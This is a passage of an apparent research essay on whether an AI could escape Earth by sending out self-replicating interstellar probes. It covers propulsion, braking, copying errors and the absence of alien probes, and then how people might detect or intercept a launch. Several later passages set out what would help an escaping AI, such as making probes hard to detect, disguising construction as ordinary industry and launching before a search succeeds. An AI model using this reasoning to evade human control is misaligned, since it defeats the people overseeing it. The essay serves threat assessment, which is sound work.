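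Antimatter would make braking far easier. With the exhaust speed of 0.57*c* that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, a probe could slow down by 0.5*c* with a mass ratio of less than three. In their energy total, they also assume that antimatter production is 50% efficient, but today's particle accelerators waste almost all the energy they use to make it.

### Braking with a magnetic sail

A probe could also slow down with a magnetic sail, a loop of superconducting wire that carries a large current. The loop's magnetic field deflects charged particles in the thin gas between the stars, which slows the probe. The sail uses no propellant, so the rocket equation doesn't apply.

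In MIRI's interview, Sandberg mentions a study by Dana Andrews and Robert Zubrin which implies that such a sail could slow a probe from 0.99*c* to ordinary interplanetary speeds in about two centuries. The probe would travel many light years while braking, a trivial distance on a flight to another galaxy. But the nearest star is only 4.25 light years away, so a probe going there would need to cruise more slowly, use a stronger sail or do part of the braking with a rocket.

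The drag weakens as the probe slows, so a rocket would probably have to do the last of the braking, but it could be a small one. If the sail slowed a probe from 0.5*c* to 0.05*c*, a rocket with exhaust at 0.1*c* would need a mass ratio of about 1.65, instead of 243 without the sail.

The main drawback is the sail's weight. Bailer-Jones writes that it would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes, even if made of light materials that don't exist yet. It is therefore useless to a probe of a few grams, but it could save a heavy one a great deal of fuel. Launching a 100-tonne payload at 0.5*c* with a sail of equal weight would take about 33 years' worth of the world's electricity if the sail had enough distance to do most of the braking. With a rocket alone, the launch would take about 3,000 years' worth.

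### How small the payload could be

Payload mass affects the total even more than speed does, because the designs range from Armstrong and Sandberg's 30 grams to Freitas's 443-tonne seed factory. The retired engineer Alan Mole proposed a one-kilogram colony mission, which Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probe* (2014) presents as a reversal of the usual giant starship. The table also includes a 100-tonne payload, which is within the range that Hein and Baxter projected for the mass of a computer matching the human brain. The table assumes a launcher without losses and a braking rocket with an exhaust velocity of 0.1*c*.

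| Payload delivered at rest | World electricity output needed at 0.1c | World electricity output needed at 0.5c |
|---|---|---|
| 30 grams | 10 seconds | 8 hours |
| 1 kilogram | 6 minutes | 11 days |
| 100 tonnes | 1 year | 3,000 years |
| 443 tonnes | 5 years | 13,000 years |

An AI with a modest industrial base could send thousands of probes if each needed to weigh only 30 grams, but if a working factory must weigh hundreds of tonnes, a single launch would be a huge project even at 0.1*c*.

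The heavy designs are much better supported. Freitas estimated the mass of each component of his ship and the chemical elements it would need, although he had to guess the make-up of more than half of the non-fuel mass. The 30-gram machine has no comparable parts list and is supported only by the analogy with acorns and bacteria. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that an asteroid is harsher than an acorn's surroundings, and suggest that the machine could move on legs like a centipede's and extract minerals with something like roots. The probe would also have to start from bare rock, without the soil, water and air that other organisms have helped to prepare for an acorn.

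The smallest probes would also be hard to power during the flight. Starlight is too faint for solar panels, batteries store too little energy, and the nuclear generators on craft such as Voyager are too heavy. Bailer-Jones notes that lighter nuclear batteries produce less than a thousandth of a watt even when they weigh many grams. A probe could shut down for most of the journey and recharge near its destination, but it would need some power to steer and begin braking.

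### Dust and gas along the way

Near the Sun, interstellar space contains about one atom per cubic centimetre, mostly hydrogen. According to Bailer-Jones, dust grains are a trillion times rarer and have only a hundredth of the gas's total mass, but they are more dangerous because each one delivers so much energy at once. Simulations suggest that about a centimetre of graphite or quartz would stop all but the largest grains, though the journey would wear away much of it. Nobody has tested such a shield at 0.05*c* to 0.1*c*. A graphite shield one metre square and a centimetre thick would weigh only about 22 kilograms.

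A very narrow probe might not need a shield for a short trip. In MIRI's interview, Sandberg estimates that one of the paper's unshielded probes could travel roughly 1,000 parsecs inside the galaxy before a fatal collision became likely. The nearest star is 1.3 parsecs away, so a probe with a cross-section of one square centimetre would have about a one in 800 chance of being destroyed on the way, even at 0.99*c*.

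A probe with a cross-section of one square metre would be 10,000 times as exposed. At 0.99*c*, it would take an average of about 13 fatal hits on the way. Slower flight is much safer, because only heavier and rarer grains then carry enough energy to destroy the probe. With the mix of grain sizes that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the same unshielded probe travelling at 0.5*c* would have about a 54% chance of arriving, rising to about 97% at 0.1*c*.

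These figures depend on the number of large grains, which nobody has measured well. Sandberg gave this question the highest priority on his list of research he wanted to see. Dust is a much bigger obstacle on longer journeys. The paper says launching probes to other galaxies directly from the Sun may be impossible, and suggests staging posts outside the Milky Way.

Gas atoms that strike a fast spacecraft penetrate a few millimetres and produce X-rays, which could harm the computers that hold the AI. Extra copies of the data would help, but they would not repair a broken processor. Hein and Baxter list protecting an AI payload from radiation among the problems that researchers have neglected.

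### Laser sails and Breakthrough Starshot

A laser sail propels a probe without an onboard engine or fuel. A powerful laser shines on a very thin mirror attached to the probe, and the light pushes the mirror as it bounces off. Robert Forward proposed the idea in 1962, according to *Propellantless space exploration* (2025).

A laser-driven sail wastes most of the energy it receives at the speeds proposed for interstellar probes. Bailer-Jones calculates that a ten-gram sail must receive about 11 gigawatt-hours of laser light to reach 0.085*c*. Less than a tenth of that becomes kinetic energy, and the reflected light carries away the rest. The laser must also deliver the energy within minutes, because the beam spreads with distance until most of it misses the sail. This would take a laser of around 100 gigawatts and a telescope array about a kilometre across. The most powerful lasers that can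 run for long periods produce about one megawatt, a hundred thousand times less.

Breakthrough Starshot, which the billionaire Yuri Milner announced in 2016, is the best-known attempt to develop the technology. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* describes a sail four metres wide, weighing about a gram, that would pull a tiny spacecraft. Laser light with a power of 100 gigawatts would accelerate the craft to 0.2*c* in ten minutes, and it would fly past Proxima Centauri about two decades later. Lasers cost around $100 per watt, so the whole array would cost $10 trillion. For the plan to be feasible, the price would have to fall to between one and five cents per watt, or $1 billion to $5 billion in total.

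Milner pledged $100 million to Starshot, but Scientific American reports that most of it never arrived and that the project's director has put the programme "on hold". James Benford, who led the project's sail team, disputes this gloomy account in *Starshot is a Success Part I* (2026). He says that Starshot paused in 2024 to restructure and find wider support, and that its first phase, which he estimates cost $25 million, found credible solutions to the main problems. He adds that these solutions are still concepts that need to be tested by experiment. The project has no launch laser or interstellar spacecraft.

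*High-Power Laser Drives Motion in Ultra-thin Photonic Crystal Lightsails* (Norder, Keşkekler and Norte, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which a laser of up to 230 watts pushed a silicon nitride mirror 1.75 micrometres in about 50 microseconds. The mirror was two millimetres wide and 200 nanometres thick, and hung from thin tethers. It moved roughly 10,000 times as far as anyone had previously measured for a single-layer sail. The laser's intensity was about 3% of what Starshot would need.

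During the experiment, uneven heating also bent the mirror within milliseconds. A temperature difference of only about 8°C between its centre and edges was enough to make it buckle. Norder and colleagues expect the bending to be worse in space because there is no air to cool the sail. A Starshot sail would have to keep its shape in a much stronger beam for several minutes.

Greenwood (2026), in *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years*, reports that researchers have also made a larger sheet of similar thickness, 60 millimetres on each side. In December 2025, a Cornell University team released small light sails from the International Space Station. According to Williams (2026), in *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions*, the team tested how the sails unfold and sent data back to the ground, leaving laser propulsion for later missions.

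Even if Starshot succeeded, an AI couldn't use it to escape, because its craft cannot brake and are too light to carry a magnetic sail to slow them down. Each would cross the target system in a few hours, unable to land on an asteroid and start mining. The launch would also severely limit the design of any factory on board, because the 2026 proposal for Proxima Centauri requires each probe to be a disc of almost even thickness to survive the acceleration. A much larger laser could launch a craft heavy enough to have its own brakes, but that craft would have to carry fuel or a magnetic sail.

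Lasers would be more useful after the first colony existed, because the colony could build its own laser and use the beam to slow sails arriving from home. Later shipments could then travel without heavy brakes.

### What works today, and the slow way out

No spacecraft has come close to the speeds in these designs. Voyager 1 is leaving the solar system at 17 kilometres per second, about 0.006% of light speed. NASA tested nuclear rockets in the 1960s, but their exhaust reached only about 10 kilometres per second, because hotter gas would have melted the engine. In 2022, the National Ignition Facility first got more energy out of a fusion pellet than its lasers delivered. Bailer-Jones notes that laser fusion still yields about 10,000 times less energy per pellet than Daedalus would need, and that the facility fires one or two pellets a day, while Daedalus would have to fire 250 a second.

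A patient AI might not need high speed. At Voyager's speed, each kilogram carries only about 40 kilowatt-hours of kinetic energy, and the probe would take about 75,000 years to reach Proxima Centauri. People are already considering missions of this length, as in the recent headline *Nonprofit wants to launch 80,000-year mission to Alpha Centauri in 2029 (video)*.

Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, simulated self-replicating probes that started at about half of Voyager's speed. The probes visited 200,000 stars in one to ten million years. They were fastest when they used the gravity of each star they passed to speed up. But Nicholson and Forgan assumed that probes build perfect copies of themselves during flight from interstellar gas, which is mostly hydrogen and helium. Real probes would have to stop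 for metals and spend time building factories.

Slow flight avoids the problems of launching and braking a fast probe, but the machine would have to keep working for tens of thousands of years. Anyone left on Earth would also have that time to build something faster, so slow flight suits an AI that expects nobody to notice it leaving.

Engineers expect faster craft to take decades to develop. Kelvin Long, a physicist who worked on Starshot, told Scientific American that a launch was likely in perhaps 30 or 40 years, not the 20 Milner had hoped for. Ellery thinks self-replicating machines may arrive before interstellar propulsion, which he expects to become practical within half a century. An AI that could do the work of many engineers and run its own factories might need much less time. It would still have to build engines, brakes and shields and test them at speeds no spacecraft has reached,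 and a failure in the brakes might not show up until years after launch.

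## Whether copying errors would stop the probes, and what the empty sky suggests

A probe that survives the flight still has to copy itself, and so do its copies. If faults build up over generations, the expansion might stop by itself. The apparent absence of alien probes might also be a sign that such machines don't work.

### Errors in the instructions

A copy can inherit faults in its instructions or in its machinery. Instructions are easier to protect because they are digital. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, give the chance that a copy is perfect as

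*F* = e^(−*RL*)

Here *R* is the chance of an error in each unit of information and *L* is the number of units. If a blueprint has a billion bits and the error rate is one in a billion, 37% of copies will be perfect. Ellery and Eiben write that space systems routinely achieve this rate, and that one in 10¹⁵ would be desirable. At that rate, one copy in a million would contain an error.

Engineers can reduce errors much further by storing several copies and using the majority value for each bit. With five copies, a bit is wrong only if at least three copies are wrong in the same place. If each copy has an error rate of one in a billion and the errors are independent, this happens about once in 10²⁶ bits. Filling the galaxy with 275 billion probes would mean copying fewer than 3 × 10²⁰ bits, so the chance of any error would be about one in 360,000. The errors might not be independent, however,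 because a fault in the machine that compares the copies could corrupt all five.

Tipler proposed a second safeguard, which is to make faulty copies useless. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum, a short number calculated from every bit of a file, might do this. A new probe would calculate the checksum of its own instructions and would not start if the result differed from the expected value. With a 64-bit checksum, about one random error in 18 billion billion would go undetected.

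Wiley also compares probes with the cells of the human body. Filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, while a body undergoes about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime. If copying a probe were as reliable as dividing a cell, the risk of a runaway "cancer" anywhere in the galaxy would be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer. Nicholson and Forgan reject the comparison because a probe would probably have many parts that each correspond to a cell, as well as complex software. With 100,000 such parts in each probe, the risk across the galaxy would be no lower than one person's risk of cancer. But they agree that the danger of mutation wouldn't stop every civilisation from building probes.

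The number of generations matters too. Ellery (2024), in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI*, says that filling the galaxy takes only 23 generations of faithful copying. Tripling the number of probes 23 times gives about 94 billion, but the probes also have to travel across the galaxy. If each probe flew only five light years before copying itself, crossing the Milky Way would take 20,000 generations. To cross it in 23 generations, each probe would have to fly more than 4,000 light years.

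A built-in limit on copying could fail too. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) proposes a row of blank memory cells that loses one cell at each replication, much as chromosomes shorten with each cell division. The probe stops copying itself when none are left. But a probe that makes two offspring per generation needs a second counter, and if that fails, the probe could multiply without limit. Natural selection would then favour the fault, because probes with broken counters would leave more descendants.

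### Errors in the machinery

A perfect blueprint doesn't guarantee a perfect machine. A slightly worn lathe makes slightly inaccurate parts, and a lathe built from those parts may be worse. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that this could end an expansion without a single error in the probes' software. His toy model gives a probe's working condition after *n* generations as

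*S*(*n*) = *q*^*n*

Kowald sets *q*, the share of function that each copy keeps, at 95%, and assumes that probes copy themselves more slowly as they degrade and stop at 10% of full function. If the first copy takes 500 years, the stars are five light years apart, and the probes fly at 0.01*c*, they cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years but need another 114,000 for the next 100. They stop copying themselves after 45 generations and never get beyond 225 light years.

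Kowald's formula implies that a line of probes could last the 20,000 generations needed to cross the galaxy only if each copy lost less than about 0.012% of its function. But function doesn't have to decline at all. Kowald's idea comes from ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, including those in new ribosomes. If ribosomes are too inaccurate, each generation is worse than the last until the cell fails. If their accuracy is above a critical level, as it normally is in living cells, the error rate stabilizes.

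Kowald also accepts that engineers could build a probe that stays above the threshold. He thinks they wouldn't bother, because greater accuracy slows replication and beings who live for at most a few thousand years want results soon. This reasoning doesn't apply to a patient AI. An AI being chased might sacrifice accuracy for speed, but its colonies could improve their factories once they were safe.

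An intelligent probe could also repair its own design, a possibility Kowald's model leaves out. It could test each new tool, scrap the bad ones and calibrate its instruments against the wavelengths of light that atoms emit. These are the same at every star, so an error in the parent's measuring equipment would not pass to the offspring. If the instructions were damaged, the probe could request a clean copy from another colony by radio. Ellery and Eiben would deny their own machines the ability to learn in order to keep them under control, which would also remove some of this capacity for repair.

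Faults that each copy can correct are much less of an obstacle than faults that accumulate. Suppose every working probe tries to make two copies, each of which works with probability *s*, and no faults are inherited. If *s* is more than a half, the chance that the whole line eventually dies out is

[(1 − *s*)/*s*]²

The line of probes has about a 1% chance of dying out if 90% of copies work, and still only an 18% chance if 70% work. It is certain to die out only if at least half of the copies fail.

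### Probes that prey on other probes

Some mutant probes might survive by taking other probes apart for materials. A probe contains refined metal and finished parts, so this could be easier than mining an asteroid. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that such predators could slow or stop the probes' expansion.

Wiley replies that predators would have trouble catching the original probes, which spread out in all directions at top speed. The predators also have to stop and build copies. A predator that appears on one side of the home star can never catch the probes leaving on the other side. It might keep the originals out of the region behind it, which Wiley calls a "predator shadow". Predators could enclose the whole expansion only if they arose independently in many places around it.

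Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested the idea with equations that ecologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. At each star, the numbers of prey (*R*) and predators (*P*) change as follows:

d*R*/d*t* = *bR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *dRP*

d*P*/d*t* = *eRP* − *gP*

Prey multiply at rate *b* until they approach *K*, the number that local resources can support. Predators eat them at rate *d*, turn them into new predators at rate *e*, and die at rate *g*. Forgan linked 500 stars into a network, started with probes at one star, and let both populations travel along the links.

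In the basic version, the predator and prey populations rise and fall for a while and then settle. With Forgan's settings, the equations for a single star balance at about 1,000 prey. Predators keep the prey population 95% below the 20,000 that the star's resources could support, but some prey survive at every star. When Forgan varied the growth rate from star to star, the populations kept fluctuating, but many prey still survived. He concluded that predators don't explain why nobody has seen a probe.

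Forgan's predators starve when they run out of prey, because they can't mine. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, thought a mutant would more likely keep its parents' ability to use raw materials. In their model, the predators drive the original probes to extinction and then multiply exponentially. In their worked example, the predators eventually grow at three-quarters of the rate at which the original probes would have grown without them.

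Chen and colleagues also warn against a "kill" code that stops a badly mutated probe from gathering resources. If the same system controls gathering and a probe's ability to recognise its own kind, one fault could damage both. This might create a predator that can feed only on other probes, and the total population would then rise and fall in cycles instead of growing. An AI that wanted its probes to spread would do better to keep the two systems separate.

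Going by these models, mutation seems to threaten the AI's plans more than it protects anyone else. If mutants replaced the AI's probes, the AI would lose its colonies, but the mutants would still use up the stars. The mutants might be easier to fight if they had lost the AI's intelligence. None of the models includes probes that can recognise a predator and defend themselves.

### What the absence of alien probes could mean

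Wiley estimated how many alien probes should be in the solar system by multiplying four guesses. He assumed that between 100,000 and 10 billion societies have existed in the galaxy, counting each settled star system separately. He also assumed that at least a tenth of them send probes, that each of those launches one to ten missions, and that each mission reaches at least 1% of the galaxy. This gives between 100 and 100 billion probes here now. With only ten societies, the same method would give between 0.01 and 100, so an empty solar system would not be very surprising.

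We may see no probes because other civilisations are rare, or because they refrain from building them, as Sagan and Newman thought. Probes may be on their way, or may have broken down before they got here. Self-replication may also be too hard, which is the explanation that would matter most for an AI.

Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, argues that such probes would be difficult to build. Factories on Earth use gravity, water and air to concentrate ores, and an asteroid offers almost none of these. Metal production needs furnaces with heat-resistant linings, which must themselves be made in a furnace. Electrical insulation is mostly plastic made from oil, and chip factories depend on tens of thousands of specialised inputs. Marinko knows of no study that works through these processes in detail for a probe. Readers replied that some asteroids are largely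 iron and nickel, and that some meteorites are 3–5% organic material. These materials would help with metal and insulation but not with chips.

Marinko also doubts that machines could survive flights of tens of thousands of years, since the longest-running spacecraft have lasted only about 50. This is a serious problem for slow probes. A probe flying at 0.1*c* could reach the nearest star within 50 years, though the colony's equipment would have to keep working or be replaced after it arrived.

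Ellery draws the opposite conclusion from the same silence. He thinks people will soon build self-replicating machines, so any other technological species would have built them too, and the absence of such machines means that no such species exists. Both explanations fit an empty solar system.

Finding no probes is strong evidence that they are difficult to build only for people who are confident that the galaxy has had many civilisations that might have built them. If you start with a 50% chance that such probes are possible and, independently, a 50% chance that enough civilisations exist to have sent one here if they could, finding no probe rules out the case in which both are true. Probes are possible in only one of the three equally likely cases that remain, so the chance that they are possible falls from 50% to 33%. From the same 50% starting point, it falls only to 47% if you were 90%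 sure that civilisations were too rare, and to 9% if you were 90% sure that there were enough of them.

### Why survivors see a quiet sky

If probes destroy young civilisations, or take over planets before intelligent life evolves, nobody is there to wonder why the sky seems empty. This is called an observation selection effect, because observations can only come from places where observers exist.

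Suppose two galaxies each have a thousand planets where intelligent life could evolve. In the first, no probes interfere and all thousand produce astronomers. In the second, probes wipe out life on 990 of them. The astronomers on the remaining ten also find that no probe has destroyed their planet. We therefore can't infer directly from our survival which kind of galaxy we live in. Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence for the first kind because it has more observers.

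The effect doesn't hide every kind of probe. Harmless probes would leave people alive to find them, so failing to find any is still evidence against them. Astronomers could also see a destructive expansion before it arrived, if it visibly changed the stars and moved slowly enough. Light from an expansion that began 50,000 light years away would arrive 450,000 years before probes travelling at 0.1*c*, but only about 500 years before probes travelling at 0.99*c*. The galaxy's ordinary appearance is therefore better evidence against slow, conspicuous probes than against fast ones.

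### Whether survival follows a power law

*Fermi and Lotka* offers another reason why probes might be rare. In 1926 Alfred Lotka found that the share of scientists who publish *n* papers is roughly proportional to 1/*n*². About 60% publish one paper, 15% publish two and 0.6% publish ten. *Fermi and Lotka* suggests that species' survival of threats follows a similar pattern, so few would last long enough to become visible across the galaxy. It extends this to probes by analogy, without modelling how they fail.

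Even if the analogy is right, an expansion wouldn't necessarily stop. Suppose a line of probes faces one deadly threat each time it doubles. Under Lotka's figures, about 1.6% of lines would survive at least 38 threats. But 38 doublings would produce 275 billion probes if none failed, so more than four billion would be expected to remain. The survival rate follows a power law, so it falls much more slowly than the number of probes grows. The threats would be a much greater obstacle if most of them came before the first few copies, when a single failure could end the line.

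### Searching the solar system

Nobody has searched the solar system thoroughly enough to rule out a small or buried probe. NASA's Dawn spacecraft visited Vesta and Ceres, the two largest objects in the asteroid belt, and found no sign of one. Kowald notes that the bright spots on Ceres are most likely ice and salt rather than artefacts. A lunar orbiter has mapped the Moon at a resolution of half a metre, also without finding an artefact. Ellery cites an estimate that finding human-sized objects in the asteroid belt would require photographing around 10,000 carbon-rich asteroids at ten centimetres per pixel.

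Ellery has proposed looking for industrial waste as well as machines. His 2024 abstract suggests searching the asteroid belt for large clay deposits left over from manufacturing. In his 2025 paper on technosignatures, he favours the Moon and is more doubtful about asteroids, because natural processes could leave similar traces there. Ellery thinks a visiting probe could have built nuclear reactors on the Moon from local materials. These would have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium, which a survey could look for. The probe might also have buried a gift, such as a machine that can build other machines, alongside useful metals for people to find once they could mine the Moon.

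One confirmed discovery of a working replicator from another star, or of the remains of its factory, would matter far more than another empty survey because it would show that such machines can be built and can cross interstellar space. Finding nothing leaves all the other explanations open.

Most of those explanations wouldn't limit an AI launched from Earth. The rarity of civilisations wouldn't stop it, since ours already exists, and it might not hold back even if other civilisations chose to. A breakdown after 45 generations could explain why no alien probe has reached us, but by then probes from Earth could have spread 225 light years in every direction, a region with about 190,000 star systems at the density of stars near the Sun. Only an obstacle that stops nearly every probe early on would prevent an escape. Trying to build a factory that makes its own chips and furnace linings from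 lunar rock would test for such an obstacle more directly than the empty sky does.

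## Whether a launch could be prevented or a probe overtaken

If self-replicating probes can work, people could stop an escape only by finding the AI before it launched one or by destroying the probe afterwards. *Hunters in the dark* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013), a poster for the Royal Astronomical Society's National Astronomy Meeting, analysed a similar contest involving the "deadly probes" that Brin had suggested as an explanation for why we see no other civilisations. These probes have to stop young civilisations from sending out probes of their own, or some of those civilisations will escape. In an escape from Earth, the AI would be in the position of the young civilisation and people in that of the deadly probes.

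Sandberg and Armstrong concluded that a breakout is hard to prevent. In their analysis, hunters can see a probe during construction, at launch and while it brakes, but not while it coasts between stars.

### When a probe is visible

How easily anyone could spot the construction work depends mainly on the size of the probe. Solar collectors covering 1,000 square kilometres could launch one tonne at 0.1*c* within weeks. Seen from the front, they would cover as much sky as an asteroid 36 kilometres across, which astronomers would hardly miss. But a square of collectors 70 metres on each side could gather enough energy in a year to launch a 30-gram payload at the same speed, along with the fuel it needs to stop.

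The work would also be easier to hide among other industry. Ivliev describes plans that companies announced in 2026. SpaceX unveiled a satellite that serves as a small data centre, ahead of a regulatory filing for up to a million of them. Its long-range plans include factories on the Moon and an electromagnetic launcher there to send satellites into deep space. These plans are still ambitions. Such a launcher would be far too slow for interstellar flight, but it could send equipment to a remote asteroid without looking suspicious. *The Search for Technosignatures* notes that nobody yet systematically monitors, at high resolution, everything that enters or leaves even Earth. Estimates of how much matter falls to Earth range from 5 to 300 tons a day.

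Telescope surveys aren't designed to find spacecraft under power. According to *The Robots are Coming* (2026), we can learn very little from current surveys about how many interstellar probes there might be. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile began a ten-year survey in June 2026. Its software finds solar system objects by linking sightings from different nights that fit an ordinary orbit. *The Robots are Coming* suggests a second look at any linked object whose acceleration beyond that due to gravity exceeds a millionth of an astronomical unit (AU, the distance from Earth to the Sun) per day squared. A craft accelerating at 1 g, the acceleration due to gravity at Earth's surface, would exceed that threshold by a factor of about 500,000. But it would travel a quarter of an AU in its first day, so the software might never link the sightings.

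A launch uses a great deal of power, but only someone in the right place might see it. *Power Beaming Leakage Radiation as a SETI Observable* (Benford and Benford, 2016) surveyed designs that push a craft with a beam of microwaves or laser light. A typical craft for 0.1*c* needs a beam of one terawatt (a trillion watts) for ten hours, and one for 0.5*c* needs 100 terawatts for years. The launcher has to aim at where the destination star will be when the craft arrives, and the beam is so narrow that even the destination usually lies outside it.

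A laser that pushes a light sail always leaks some light past it. *Optical Flashes from Beam-Driven Light Sails* (Guillochon and Loeb, 2026) considers a 1.5-terawatt laser array that sends one-tonne craft between planets. Even with precise control, about 5% of the light misses the sail, and a space telescope anywhere in the galaxy could see the flash if the beam pointed at it. But by the paper's formula, the leaked light would still be only about 600,000 kilometres wide after travelling a light year, less than half the width of the Sun. People elsewhere in the solar system would therefore have to look for the launcher's waste heat, or for light reflected by the sail.

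If a beam has to push the craft for years, people have a good chance to interfere, because disabling the launcher before it finishes would leave the craft at a lower speed. A coilgun has no beam to notice and could finish the launch within minutes.

Once the probe is coasting, it gives off only faint heat. *Detectability of Thermal Emission from Sub-Relativistic Objects* (Hoang and Loeb, 2020) calculates that, for the James Webb Space Telescope to detect it, an object moving at about 0.1*c* would have to be about half a metre in size at a distance of 1 AU, 100 metres at 10 AU and 400 metres at 100 AU. The paper adds that most sky surveys discard anything that moves too fast across the sky. A probe at 0.5*c* would be 50 AU away within 14 hours. *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (Yurtsever and Wilkinson, 2015) proposes looking for the microwave background, the faint radiation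 left over from the Big Bang, reflecting off a fast spacecraft. This works best for large craft moving very close to light speed, so it would be little help in detecting a small probe at 0.5*c*.

A probe would be brighter while braking. *Novel Technosignatures* (Jackson and Benford, 2020) reproduces Robert Zubrin's estimates, in which a nuclear-powered starship radiates 120,000 terawatts, thousands of times as much power as humanity uses, and telescopes could see it from 300 light years away. If a one-tonne payload braked from 0.5*c* over a year, with rocket exhaust at 0.1*c*, its engine would produce only about 3.5 terawatts. Even if all of this came out as light, the same telescopes could see it from no more than about 1.6 light years away, well short of the nearest star.

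A probe leaving Earth would look dimmer from Earth than one approaching. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) explains that a ship's exhaust may look brighter to observers when the ship is approaching them at close to light speed, and *Scouting the spectrum for interstellar travellers* (2012) finds that ships heading towards Earth are the easiest to see. By the formula in *Novel Technosignatures*, a source receding at 0.5*c* appears a ninth as bright as it would at rest. Light from the probe's braking would also take more than four years to reach Earth, and by then the probe would already be mining.

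### How many interceptors it would take

Sandberg and Armstrong turned these phases into a formula. Suppose interceptors are scattered at random with an average density *ρ*, and each destroys any probe it detects. A sphere of radius *r* then contains 4π*ρr*³/3 interceptors on average, and the chance that it contains none is e raised to minus that number. A probe survives only if no interceptor is within range in any of the three visible phases. If the ranges for construction, launch and braking are *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃, and a civilisation sends *N* probes, the expected number of survivors is

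*N* exp[−4π*ρ*(*r*₁³ + *r*₂³ + *r*₃³)/3]

They set *N* at 4 billion, roughly one probe for every galaxy that Armstrong and Sandberg considered within reach at 0.99*c*. With a range of 50 AU in each phase, hunters would need about 7.4 interceptors per solar system (a sphere with a radius of 50 AU) to reduce the expected number of survivors to one.

An expected number is a reasonable measure when there are billions of probes, but it is misleading for a rogue AI that sends only a few. The AI succeeds if any probe gets through, so people should care about the chance that at least one survives. If each probe has a chance *q* of surviving, independently of the others, this is

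1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

With one interceptor per solar system and a range of 50 AU in each phase, *q* is e⁻³, or about 5%. If an AI sent ten probes, an average of 0.5 would survive, but there would be a 40% chance that at least one got through. With a hundred probes, that chance would be over 99%. Even with the 7.4 interceptors in Sandberg and Armstrong's example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 4 billion probes escapes.

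The table shows how many interceptors per solar system would give people a 99% chance of stopping every probe.

| Detection range in each phase | One probe | Ten probes | 4 billion probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 AU | 1.5 | 2.3 | 8.9 |
| 10 AU | 190 | 290 | 1,100 |
| 1 AU | 190,000 | 290,000 | 1.1 million |

Stopping 4 billion probes takes only about six times as many interceptors as stopping one. Detection range matters far more, because halving it multiplies the number of interceptors needed by eight. An AI with limited resources would therefore do better to make its probes hard to see than to build many of them.

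The formula overstates the chance of stopping a first escape from Earth. People would have no interceptors at the destination, so they could not catch the probe while it brakes. And if the AI built and launched the probe in the same place, the same interceptors would watch both phases, so watching the launch would add little to the chance of catching it. With one interceptor per solar system, a single probe's chance of survival would then rise from 5% to 37%.

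If the AI built all its probes at that one site, they would share this 37% chance, however many there were. If it used ten well-separated sites, at least one would almost certainly be out of range, but people would almost certainly discover one of the others. That discovery could start a search for the rest, so spreading out helps the AI only if it can launch before the search succeeds.

People could also detect a probe and still be unable to destroy it. Light from a launch 50 AU away would reach Earth in about seven hours, but an interceptor sent from Earth at 100 kilometres per second would take more than two years to reach the launch site. If the launch were the first warning, the probe would have left long before the interceptor arrived. People would have time to respond only if they detected the construction, and an AI that knew this would try to make the construction look like ordinary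 work.

### Striking before the launch

The hunters could also attack a civilisation before it launched its probes. In Sandberg and Armstrong's model of pre-emption, the median time between a civilisation becoming detectable and launching its probes is 200 years. In that time, a signal from the civilisation has to reach the hunters, and they have to travel to it. If they fly at 0.5*c*, they have to start within about 67 light years, and they would still be too late for the half of civilisations that launch sooner.

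In the interview *Where are the aliens?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Sandberg thought that a fast civilisation might take 100 to 200 years after its first radio transmissions to spread through space and become very hard to wipe out, so killer machines would have to act within about a century. He put the chance that such machines explain why we see no aliens at 1% or less, partly because rival strains of machines would fight each other with ever more resources, and astronomers ought to see the fighting.

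Sandberg also said that the best defence against hostile replicators would be a widely dispersed police force of machines that can repair and copy themselves. To guard the whole solar system this way, people would therefore need much the same technology as the AI. If they had it first, they could put watchers near every large asteroid before the AI could use one, but they would also have to trust whatever ran the watchers.

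People have one big advantage over Sandberg and Armstrong's hunters, because the AI would start in the same solar system. A warning from as far away as Neptune would reach Earth in about four hours, rather than decades. But an AI might need only months or years to get from its first suspicious act to a launch, and it would know to hide, unlike a young civilisation sending out radio signals.

Another civilisation might conceivably stop the probes. In the interview, Sandberg described his idea that old civilisations are sleeping until the universe gets colder, when the same energy will allow far more computing. They might leave machines to protect their resources, and those machines would presumably block self-replicating probes. He gave this idea about a 10% chance of being true, but Wiblin and Harris note that a later paper strongly disputes its physics. The idea is too doubtful to rely on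 as a safeguard against a launch.

### How soon a chaser has to leave

Suppose a probe leaves at speed *v*, and a chaser leaves *t* years later at a higher speed *u*. After flying for *T* years, the chaser has covered a distance *uT* and the probe *v*(*T* + *t*). These are equal when *T* = *vt*/(*u* − *v*), so the chaser draws level at a distance of

*uvt*/(*u* − *v*)

A chaser at 0.99*c* that leaves one year after a probe at 0.5*c* catches up about one light year from home. A chaser at 0.55*c* would have to fly 5.5 light years, and the probe could have stopped at the nearest star by then.

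To reach a star at distance *D* before the probe does, the chaser has to leave within

*D*/*v* − *D*/*u*

The table gives this deadline for the nearest star, 4.25 light years away, ignoring the time for speeding up and braking.

| Speed of the probe | Chaser at 0.2c | Chaser at 0.5c | Chaser at 0.99c | Signal at light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 21 years | 34 years | 38 years | 38 years |
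| 0.5c | Too slow | Too slow | 4.2 years | 4.25 years |
| 0.99c | Too slow | Too slow | Too slow | 16 days |

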